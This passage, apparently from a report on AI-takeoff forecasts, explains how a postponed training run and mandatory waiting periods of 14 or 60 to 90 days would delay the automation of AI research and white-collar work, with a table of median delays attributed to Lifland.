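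The effect is so small because research doesn't stop. Anthropic's staff and its existing models keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, and the company can use those algorithms in the delayed run. What the company loses is six weeks of help from the new model. If that help would have made research 6% faster, the loss is

$$0.06\times 42\text{ days}\approx 2.5\text{ days}$$

of research. The feedback loop doesn't magnify this loss. If the pace depends only on how good the company's AI and algorithms are, a company that falls 2.5 days behind goes through the same stages as before, each 2.5 days late.

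The result would imply 6% in this simplified calculation, but other assumptions would give a longer delay. If the new model made research 50% faster, the same six-week postponement would cause a 21-day delay. The delay would also be longer if researchers could learn what they needed only from very large training runs, or if the postponed run would itself have produced the dangerous capability. But the delay could be close to zero if a competitor were about to reach that capability first.

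The project could not have made this estimate before August 2026, when it added training runs to its model.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they target the feedback loop itself. During a waiting period, a company may not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic will try a period of 14 days, and Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90. Lifland gives these median delays, assuming that the rule stays in force throughout takeoff:

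| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer period's figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

The later milestone moves more because the same wait slows research more as progress speeds up. If AI's improvement doubles the pace of research every six months, researchers whose AI is always 14 days out of date work about 5% slower than they would with the latest AI. If the pace doubles every four weeks, they work about 29% slower.

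The measures so far would move the dates by much less than the forecasters' uncertainty, which spans years. A bigger response could move them by more. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A forecaster who gives an unconditional date therefore has to predict what governments and companies will do as well as how fast research could go.
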